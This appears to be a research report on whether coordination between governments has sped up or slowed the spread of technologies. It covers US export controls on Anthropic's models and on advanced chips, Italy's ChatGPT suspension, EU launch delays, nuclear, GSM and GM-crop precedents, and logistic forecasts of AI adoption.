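On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July.

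Many foreign institutions waited longer for Mythos 5. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA received it only in September, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The wait lasted more than three months, and the export controls were in force for only 18 days of it. Bloomberg attributes much of the delay to negotiations over the type and scope of ENISA's access, which the American restrictions had complicated.

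#### What an 18-day interruption can show

The order is good evidence that a government can cut off a centrally hosted model within hours, but much weaker evidence about long-run adoption. If a country would otherwise take eight years to reach some level of AI use, an 18-day delay would lengthen that time by 0.6%. This probably overstates the effect, because users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. Measuring the effect would require data on the use of Fable 5 and its rivals before, during and after the interruption.

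Regular delays before each release would not necessarily slow adoption much either. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. If every new model reached users 30 days later, the delay would stay at 30 days rather than grow with each release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

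The larger effect could come from customers' new fear of losing access. A foreign bank might pay for a second supplier, choose a weaker model that it can run on its own computers, or postpone reorganising its work around AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable policy is bad for investors and for cooperation with allies, and notes that some countries prefer Chinese open models. A country could switch to such models without using less AI.

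### Controls on advanced chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a policy that has changed course several times but become broader overall. The US can restrict the chips themselves largely on its own because the leading designer, Nvidia, is American and US rules also cover certain chips that foreign factories make using American technology.

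Controlling exports of chipmaking equipment requires more cooperation between governments because Japan and the Netherlands are major suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. In 2023, after talks with the United States, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's less advanced machines.

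The American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment are separate national rules that the three governments brought closer together, not treaty obligations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works similarly, but its members publish common guidelines. Each of the three governments still decides on its own licences, so Chinese manufacturers could buy some machines from one country even after another country had restricted comparable ones. But without Dutch and Japanese participation, China would still have had other suppliers for some of the most important machines.

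#### The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had few restrictions, China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained largely shut out, and most other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it.

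The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone, although it covered almost every country. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026. Because the rule's chip limits never took effect, they provide no evidence of how worldwide limits affect adoption. Uncertainty about the rule may still have influenced companies' decisions about where to build data centres.

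#### Licensing at the end of 2026

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Before then, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service.

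The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which have similar processing power but slower connections between them. The new rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Data centres that already exceed the threshold for customers covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

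The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the government added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Local users may still get AI services, but more of them will depend on American suppliers.

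The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, describes two aims in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and keeping sensitive technology from rivals. Licensing can serve both aims if officials approve safe buyers quickly. Slow approval delays customers the government does not want to stop.

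#### Supply

The controls limit which chips China can buy legally. In November 2026 the best chip available under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's most advanced. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the low orders reflect Chinese policy as well as American restrictions, so they do not measure the effect of the controls.

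#### Substitution

Chinese developers can make up for missing imports by buying domestic chips, renting foreign ones, obtaining restricted chips illegally or writing software that needs less computing power. A ban on new sales also takes time to affect development, because developers can keep using the chips they have. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits. The United States blocked further H800 sales in October 2023, but DeepSeek could still use its existing chips, and it released V3 more than a year later.

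Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He belongs to the government that imposes the controls, so he has an interest in presenting them as effective. Even if he is right about the best chips, a company can sometimes use a larger number of weaker ones, though it will need more electricity and engineering. The government's decision to restrict rented computing suggests that officials considered it a significant substitute for buying chips.

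#### Actual AI use

Chip controls have not prevented widespread use of AI in China. Microsoft's estimates, which are uncertain, suggest that the share of people there using AI more than doubled after DeepSeek's release in the third year of the controls. The estimates cannot show how many people would have used AI without the controls.

A shortage of chips might not reduce the number of AI users, because a company with too little computing power could instead give each customer a smaller model or a lower daily limit. A shortage would matter more for systems that work for hours on a single task, because each user needs much more computing power. Limits on chips that had little effect on the spread of chatbots could therefore have a larger effect on the spread of transformative AI.

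### Privacy and competition law in Europe

#### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an emergency order against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It found no legal basis for the company's mass collection of personal data to train its models, and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

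The block stayed within Italy because OpenAI could estimate users' locations from their internet addresses. Anthropic had no comparable way to identify foreign nationals. No other EU member banned ChatGPT, though the same privacy law applied across the EU. In April, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force to exchange information about the chatbot.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied the suspension in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly data on the work of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries, and compared the change in Italian developers' output with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of events that affected all the countries equally.

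Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted combination of other countries whose earlier internet activity had followed a similar path, and found that Italians made significantly more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Their explanation is that developers lost time looking for ways to regain access and returned to normal once they found them.

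The 50% fall is too large to be a reliable measure of ChatGPT's contribution. Output on GitHub varies from day to day, and the fall was measured over only two days. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks.

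The study mainly shows how easily skilled users can evade a national block. Programmers are more likely than most people to know how to disguise their location, so the suspension may have kept a larger share of the general public from using ChatGPT. The four-week suspension was also too short to show whether a permanent ban would have changed how Italian firms organised their work.

#### Why some products reached the EU late

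Several companies have launched AI products in the EU later than elsewhere. The evidence that European law caused the delay varies.

| Product | Earlier launch | EU launch | Law at issue | Evidence of a legal cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in 180 countries | July 2023 | GDPR | Ireland's regulator said Google had not provided enough information about privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023, in the US | March 2025 | GDPR | Ireland's regulator asked Meta to delay training on European users' posts |
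| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024, in the US | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Apple's own statement |

Regulators publicly confirmed their role in the first two delays, but that does not show that the law caused the full length of each delay. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, saying that without European data it could offer only a second-rate product. When it launched the assistant in 2025, it said it had not trained the model on EU users' data. Meta could therefore have launched without that data earlier, and part of the delay came from its decision about which version to offer.

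Apple attributed its delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large technology companies to let rival products work with theirs. It said complying could weaken users' privacy and security. No regulator had ordered it to withhold the features. That part of the law did not apply to Macs, and Apple did offer the features on them in the EU, which supports its explanation. But the features reached iPhones in the EU in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple might not have served many European customers much sooner even without the law.

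None of these delays resulted from duties under the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. The Act entered into force in August 2024, after all three delays had begun or been announced, and its obligations for general-purpose models started a year later. Companies may still have acted in anticipation of the law, but that is harder to establish than a regulator's request.

The AI Act is also a form of binding coordination, because it applies the same rules in all 27 EU member states. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes requirements on others. Like other shared rules, these can delay a product or keep it off the EU market, but they also save companies from complying with 27 different national laws.

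The three delays lasted two to eighteen months, far less than the decades that many earlier technologies took to reach poorer countries. They don't represent all AI products, because a list of late launches leaves out products that reached Europe and the United States at the same time, as ChatGPT did.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China matter most for any worldwide agreement, because companies there develop most of the leading models. Their leaders first addressed AI in a narrow military setting in 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports.

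The May summit changed little about trade in AI technology. China and the United States created a Board of Trade, but it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. That would exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls, where an agreement could most directly change access.

In September the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.)

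Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

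None of these understandings limits civilian deployment of AI. The dialogue and the incident channel commit the two governments to talk. The Shenzhen understanding concerns military decisions, and nobody has announced a way to check whether either side complies with it. The incident channel could still affect deployment indirectly, because if it helped the two governments contain an accident, they might have less reason to impose sudden restrictions afterwards.

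Wider international commitments also leave companies free to release their models. The declaration that governments adopted in New Delhi in February 2026 supports broader access to AI but does not oblige them to provide it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but each country makes that decision itself.

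The G7 has discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House warns that this would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Such an agreement could speed adoption in participating countries and delay it elsewhere, so its effect on average adoption worldwide would depend on which countries could join.

### Proposals to slow frontier AI

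Some researchers and politicians want governments or companies to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause voluntarily, but the leading companies continued training.

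Companies have since joined the debate. According to Chatham House, Anthropic repeated calls for a global pause in June 2026, the same month it objected to the recall of Fable 5. A company can consistently want all developers to slow down under common rules and oppose an order that applies only to its own product. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of far more capable systems. US Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports.

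Pausing the training of new models would not necessarily slow the spread of existing ones. Firms could use the time to reorganise around systems they already had, and some might invest more readily if they did not expect a better model within months. But if transformative AI requires capabilities that no existing system has, a long pause would delay it. Chatham House points out that restricting finished models just before release, by contrast, does not slow development at the frontier, so a company could keep building stronger systems while customers waited.

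Competition from other countries could also undermine a pause by one country, and neither the American nor the Chinese government supports slowing down. Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent wants the United States to stay ahead of China and considers that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

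Chinese officials put more emphasis on international governance but present it as compatible with rapid development. In 2025 China's cabinet set a target for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 90% penetration by 2030. A government with that goal might accept safety requirements, but it would have little reason to agree to a general slowdown in deployment.

There may be room for a narrower agreement. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump also ruled out rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Shared safety tests might meet both conditions, and could speed up trade if each country accepted the other's results. But the two governments had not announced any such tests by early December, and the United States had tightened its chip controls the week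 the leaders met.

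## Whether coordination changed the speed in these cases

The table compares the five technologies. Its last column rates the evidence that joint action by governments changed how quickly each one spread.

| Technology | What governments tried to do together | Binding constraint | Observed pace | Evidence that coordination changed the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | Little or nothing, in the main histories | Old factories that were still worth running | Motors rose from 5% to 78% of US factory power capacity in 30 years | None, because there was hardly any coordination to assess |
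| Mobile phones | Agree on one European standard, its frequencies and a launch date | Price of phones, network coverage and licences | GSM grew from 1 million users in 1993 to 10 million in 1995 | Moderate for earlier launches, weak for later growth |
| Nuclear power | Share reactors and fuel, and control equipment useful for weapons | Demand for electricity and size of the market, later also cost | Reached about 30 countries in three decades, then very few new ones | Moderate that alliances spread reactors, weak that controls slowed nuclear electricity |
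| GM crops | Approve crops jointly in the EU; follow a common import procedure elsewhere | Approval in Europe, often a lack of suitable seed in Africa | 3 to 22 years from 10% to 90% of a crop's area in the main adopting countries, almost no planting in most of the EU | Fairly strong within the EU, weak for Africa |
| AI | Hold talks, sign declarations and bring some export controls closer together | Internet access for many people in poor countries, reorganisation for firms | An estimated 18.8% of working-age people by mid-2026 | Almost none for long-run adoption |

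The five technologies have no common measure of speed, so the table cannot show whether coordinated technologies spread faster or slower than the others. The evidence that coordination had an effect on speed is strongest where governments acted together on whatever was limiting adoption, such as approvals for GM crops in the EU or the size of the market for GSM phones.

There has been little joint action on AI to assess. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, describes international coordination on AI up to then as defining risks and setting voluntary standards. The later dialogue between the United States and China does not limit civilian use either, and the order on Claude Fable 5 was unilateral.

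### The missing counterfactual

Measuring the effect of GSM would require knowing how fast mobile phones would have spread in Europe without it. Countries that did not adopt GSM are a poor comparison, because governments do not choose at random when to coordinate. European governments agreed on GSM when mobile phones already looked valuable, and the nuclear suppliers began meeting after India's test showed the danger. A simple comparison therefore mixes the effect of an agreement with the effects of whatever led governments to make it.

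This can make joint promotion look more effective than it is. It can also make a restriction look useless even when it works. If governments restrict the technologies that are spreading fastest, those technologies may still spread faster than unrestricted ones, even after the restriction slows them down.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studies this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. An earlier study by Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions.

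Much of the change came before governments signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in about the four years before signing, when their behaviour was already statistically indistinguishable from that of signatories. The Fund encouraged governments to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions, so signing partly reflected changes a country had already made. After adjusting for unmeasured reasons to sign, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that the treaty itself had little effect.

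Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can both attract governments that are already willing and hold them to their promise afterwards, and they questioned the assumptions behind von Stein's statistical correction. The fall in restrictions before signing is also ambiguous, because some governments may have removed theirs to qualify. Similarly, companies that expect a common standard may start designing products for it before any government has signed. A study that counts only from the signature would miss this.

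More studies do not necessarily settle whether coordination changed how fast a technology spread. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers 13 quantitative studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reached different results. One difficulty is that there are few non-members to compare with members.

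#### Countries that join at different dates

Better evidence would come from similar countries that joined the same arrangement at different times. Suppose 10% of firms in each of two countries use some technology in 2030. One country joins an agreement to recognise foreign approvals that year, and the other joins in 2035. By 2035, the share has reached 30% in the first country and 22% in the second. The difference of 8 percentage points is an estimate of the effect of five years of membership. This estimate is more convincing if adoption in the second country speeds up after it joins.

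This comparison works only if adoption in the two countries followed similar paths before 2030. The estimate will be too high if the first country joined early because its firms were unusually keen on the technology. It will be too low if the agreement made the product cheaper in both countries, as GSM may have done for buyers in countries that never signed an agreement.

Joining the EU comes fairly close to this design, because a new member adopts many common rules for reasons that have little to do with any single technology. Romanian farmers grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans until Romania joined in 2007, when they had to stop because the EU had not approved that soybean for planting. This is only one crop in one country, but it is better evidence that a joint rule reduced adoption than the EU's low average is, because the farmers had already shown that they wanted the seed.

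A comparable study of AI could follow neighbouring countries that start accepting one another's safety tests in different years. It would need to measure firms' use of AI the same way in every country, starting several years before the first country began accepting the others' tests.

### When a shorter delay saves time

Even an agreement that clearly removes a delay may not speed up adoption. Suppose a regulator takes two years to approve a medical AI system, and hospitals take ten years to reorganise their work around it. Governments then agree to accept one another's tests, which halves the approval time.

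If hospitals start reorganising only after approval, the total time is A + R, where A is how long approval takes and R is how long reorganising takes. If they start when the approval process starts, the total is the longer of the two, max(A, R).

| | Approval takes 2 years | Approval takes 1 year | Governments ban the system for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 12 years | 11 years | 30 years |
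| Side by side | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |

The agreement saves one year of twelve in the first row and nothing in the second. Most real cases probably fall between the two. For example, a hospital waiting for a system can digitise its records and train staff, but it can't learn from using the system until it arrives.

How much hospitals prepare before approval depends partly on whether they trust the approval date. If they are sure that approval will come in two years, they can start preparing at once. Full overlap would cut the total from 12 years to 10, while halving the approval time would cut it only to 11 if hospitals still waited to begin. GSM's promised launch date similarly let manufacturers develop phones while operators built networks. Governments might therefore speed up AI adoption more by agreeing on predictable rules than by agreeing on quick ones.

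Faster approval can save at most two years, but an enforced 20-year ban makes even hospitals that have finished preparing wait the full 20 years. Few hospitals would spend money preparing for a product they might never be able to buy, so 30 years is a more realistic estimate than 20.

### What makes a joint restriction hold

A long ban has this effect only if governments keep enforcing it and buyers cannot get the product elsewhere. These conditions are easier to meet when there are few suppliers, because fewer governments have to agree. Seven countries were enough to start coordinating the trade in nuclear equipment, but any Argentine farmer with saved GM soybeans could supply a neighbour in Brazil.

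Other governments also need to be able to see violations. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Supporters of the treaty argue that sharing information makes countries less uncertain about what others are doing and makes cheating riskier. But inspections do not remove a government's wish for a weapon, as North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty showed.

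Agreement that a technology is dangerous can matter more than friendly relations. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and the EU never agreed on whether GM crops were dangerous, even though they are allies.

Even governments that agree on a danger may reject a plan that favours a rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, discusses early proposals to give an international organisation a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activities. The proposals failed, although the review says they widened the range of options people considered possible. It also cites Boudreaux and others, who argue that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

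Finally, governments and companies are more likely to comply when they have little to gain from breaking the agreement. South Korea gave up a reprocessing plant and still built a large reactor fleet. A country that gave up advanced AI while its competitors used it could lose much more.

#### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Some technologies spread slowly even though no treaty restricts them. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them.

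The group has investigated three cases, which Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises:

- **Geoengineering**, here spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research it would need.
- **Nuclear power** has faced bans and costly regulation in many countries, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
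- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow such trials.

These estimates are rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the project's list of cases, puts the cost of restricting nuclear power at only $1–10 billion a year. The list also mentions GM crops and several kinds of weapons, but nobody in the project has investigated those cases yet.

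Korzekwa does not attribute any of the three cases mainly to an agreement between governments. He emphasises social norms, especially when enforceable regulation backs them, and regulators' incentives. Regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. If regulators in many countries have the same incentives, a technology can be slow almost everywhere without any coordination.

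Human cloning may be another example. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes it as economically valuable but barely pursued in any country, even without explicit coordination. Some countries have coordinated explicitly, though. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol bans human cloning in the countries that ratified it, but neither the United States nor China is a party.

#### Objections to these collections of cases

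*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of the automation company Mechanize, argues that such cases reveal little about AI. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectric dams. Cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is a short test. The founders expect restrictions to fail whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide, and consider nuclear weapons a fairer test.

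The point about substitutes is a good one. Korzekwa is also unsure how strongly any company or government was tempted to pursue nuclear power or faster vaccines, because much of the benefit would have gone to the general public. He expects companies to capture more of the value of AI.

Nuclear weapons do not clearly support the critics, though. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on technological restraint, Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American limits on encryption software in the 1990s as failures, but each was a measure by one government, so they are weak evidence of what several could have done together. The critics also accept that restrictions can delay a technology. A delay of twenty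 years would greatly change a forecast of when AI comes into use, even if everyone eventually adopted it. The critics' company would benefit from faster automation, which is a reason for some caution about their conclusion.

Collections of cases can't show how often restraint succeeds. Ten successful restrictions could come from twelve attempts or two hundred. AI Impacts looks for technologies that people held back from, which makes restraint look common. Maas points to the opposite bias, since people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that were planned but never built.

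In his own essay, Maas is cautious about whether AI could be restrained in this way. In the past, single countries could more easily restrain a technology when it needed long development with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. Maas considers these features absent or weaker in AI.

### Chips, hosted models and downloadable models

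The conditions for a lasting restriction differ so much between forms of AI that a single answer for "AI" would be misleading.

Advanced chips are the most promising target for joint limits because they have few suppliers and inspectors can count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes binding and verifiable controls on computing power, with registries and certification like those in some trade and finance regimes. But finding out what chips are being used for is harder than counting them. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, while a nuclear power station is obvious early in its construction.

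The main weakness of chip limits is political. The current controls are meant to preserve an American lead, which China has no reason to accept as fair, and China is developing its own chips. Limits agreed among allies could therefore last for some years but also give China more reason to replace the suppliers it has lost. A worldwide limit would need terms that both the United States and China preferred to competing. Joint action could also speed up adoption if the supplier countries agreed on simple, reliable licences.

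**Hosted models** run on computers that the developer controls or rents, so one government can cut off access alone, as the order on Fable 5 showed. If comparable models exist abroad, it needs other governments to act too, because users can change supplier in minutes. Easy switching also makes it profitable to stay outside an agreement. If American companies withdrew a type of system, a foreign rival that kept selling it could gain their customers. A joint limit would probably have to include every country with a competitive developer, currently at least the United States and China. If the same governments instead accepted one another's safety tests, hosted models could reach new countries almost immediately, because there is little to ship or install.

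**Freely downloadable models** are the hardest to restrict, because people can copy them and run them privately. Governments would have to act before a developer published the weights, and a single developer in a country outside the agreement could undo their work. Large models still need many chips to run, so chip limits would restrict how many people could use them at once.

A ban on using a downloadable model could still affect adoption. Hospitals and banks face regulatory inspections and could lose their licences, so most would comply even if copies were easy to find. The ban could delay the reorganisation of those industries by years while hobbyists and small firms kept using the model.

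## Forecasting adoption from past rates

To estimate an agreement's effect, a forecaster first needs to know how fast AI would spread without it. The usual method is to fit a curve to recent figures and extend it. For example, Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, and Infobae (2026) reports that Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter was 18.8%. Curves that fit both figures can reach 50% at very different dates.

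### A projection from two quarters

Rearranging the logistic formula turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(y / (K − y)) = a + bt

With a ceiling K of 100%, the calculation has four steps:

1. For the first quarter, ln(17.8 / 82.2) = −1.530.
2. For the second quarter, ln(18.8 / 81.2) = −1.463.
3. The line therefore rises by b = 0.0669 a quarter.
4. At 50%, ln(50 / 50) = 0, so the line has 1.463 left to climb. This takes 1.463 / 0.0669 = 21.9 quarters, or about 5.5 years.

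With a ceiling of 60%, the two values are −0.863 and −0.785, and b is 0.0786. Adoption of 50% is five sixths of this ceiling, where the curve is already flattening, and corresponds to a value of ln(50 / 10) = 1.609. Reaching it takes 30.4 quarters, or about 7.6 years. With a ceiling of 30%, adoption never reaches 50%.

| Ceiling | b per quarter | Forecast for third quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2029 | Years to reach 50% |
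|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0669 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 5.5 |
| 60% | 0.0786 | 19.8% | 23.1% | 32.4% | 7.6 |
| 30% | 0.1402 | 19.8% | 22.4% | 27.0% | never |

All three curves pass through both of Microsoft's figures. The formula has three unknowns (K, a and b), and two points provide only two equations, so a curve can fit both points perfectly with any ceiling above 18.8%. One more quarter of data would hardly help distinguish the curves, because all three give 19.8% for the third quarter of 2026. Even a year later, the forecasts for ceilings of 60% and 100% differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

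Small errors in the figures can also change the forecast a lot. Microsoft rounds its figures to one decimal place, so the true rise could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 points. With a ceiling of 100%, rounding alone means adoption could reach 50% in anywhere from 5.0 to 6.1 years. If each figure were wrong by 0.2 points, in opposite directions, the range would be 3.9 to 9.2 years. An error that affects both figures equally matters much less. Adding two points to each changes the forecast only from 5.5 years to 5.4.

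The forecast also depends on which periods the forecaster compares. Microsoft reported a rise of 1.2 points between the two halves of 2025. At that rate, on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, adoption would take 8.1 years to grow from 18.8% to 50%. The next rise, from 16.3% to 17.8%, gives 5.2 years if the figures are four and a half months apart, but 3.4 years if the forecaster treats them as one quarter apart.

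Fitting a logistic curve to all four figures would still not produce a usable estimate of the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth in users falls steadily as adoption approaches the ceiling, and the rate of that fall indicates where the ceiling is. In Microsoft's series, growth rose from about 3.9% a quarter during 2025 to 6.0%, then fell to 5.6%.

A change in measurement method could distort the forecast more than any of these errors. Suppose the true share rises to 19.8% and Microsoft's planned wider count of AI services adds another two points. A forecaster who compared the new 21.8% with the old 18.8% would expect the world to reach 50% in less than two years.

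#### Other evidence about the ceiling

Forecasters can't infer the ceiling on adoption from the curve, so they need other evidence. Internet access is one limit. Microsoft's access rates for the Global North and South imply that roughly 70% of people are online, and with that ceiling, adoption reaches 50% in about 6.5 years. The ceiling can rise as more people get internet access.

Data from countries with high adoption don't show clearly where adoption will level off. In the United Arab Emirates, the share of users rose from 70.1% to 73.3% in a single quarter, so a national ceiling can be well above 70%. But in Norway, which had the fifth-highest share, it rose by only 0.8 points to 49.4%. Norway may be approaching a much lower ceiling, or it may have had a slow quarter.

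Some people may not want AI. In an OECD survey, 43% of older adults saw no need for it, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). Only 14% of people aged 55 to 74 used generative AI, compared with 68% of those aged 16 to 24. But such attitudes can change. Internet use in the older group rose from 58% in 2015 to 87% in 2025.

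The ceiling also depends on what counts as use. Microsoft includes occasional users, so a count of daily users would start lower and probably level off lower. A broader measure may already have passed 50%. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports that generative AI has reached 53% of the world's population, a figure it attributes to Stanford University's annual AI Index. It also puts the American share at 28.3% and the Emirati share at 64%, which are similar to Microsoft's estimates, so the 53% must come from a different measure. A forecast of when AI use will reach 50% therefore needs to define use.

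### Bias in early curve fits

Even with many more observations, an early curve is a poor guide to its own ceiling. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied this problem in the Bass model, a standard tool for forecasting sales of new products:

new adopters per period = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

N is the number of people who have already adopted, and m is the ceiling. p is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, and q measures how much existing users encourage the rest. If p is zero, the model is the logistic curve, with q in place of b and m in place of K.

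Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. Reliable estimates would have stayed about the same, but these moved in a consistent direction. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. Wherever the data ended, the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by then.

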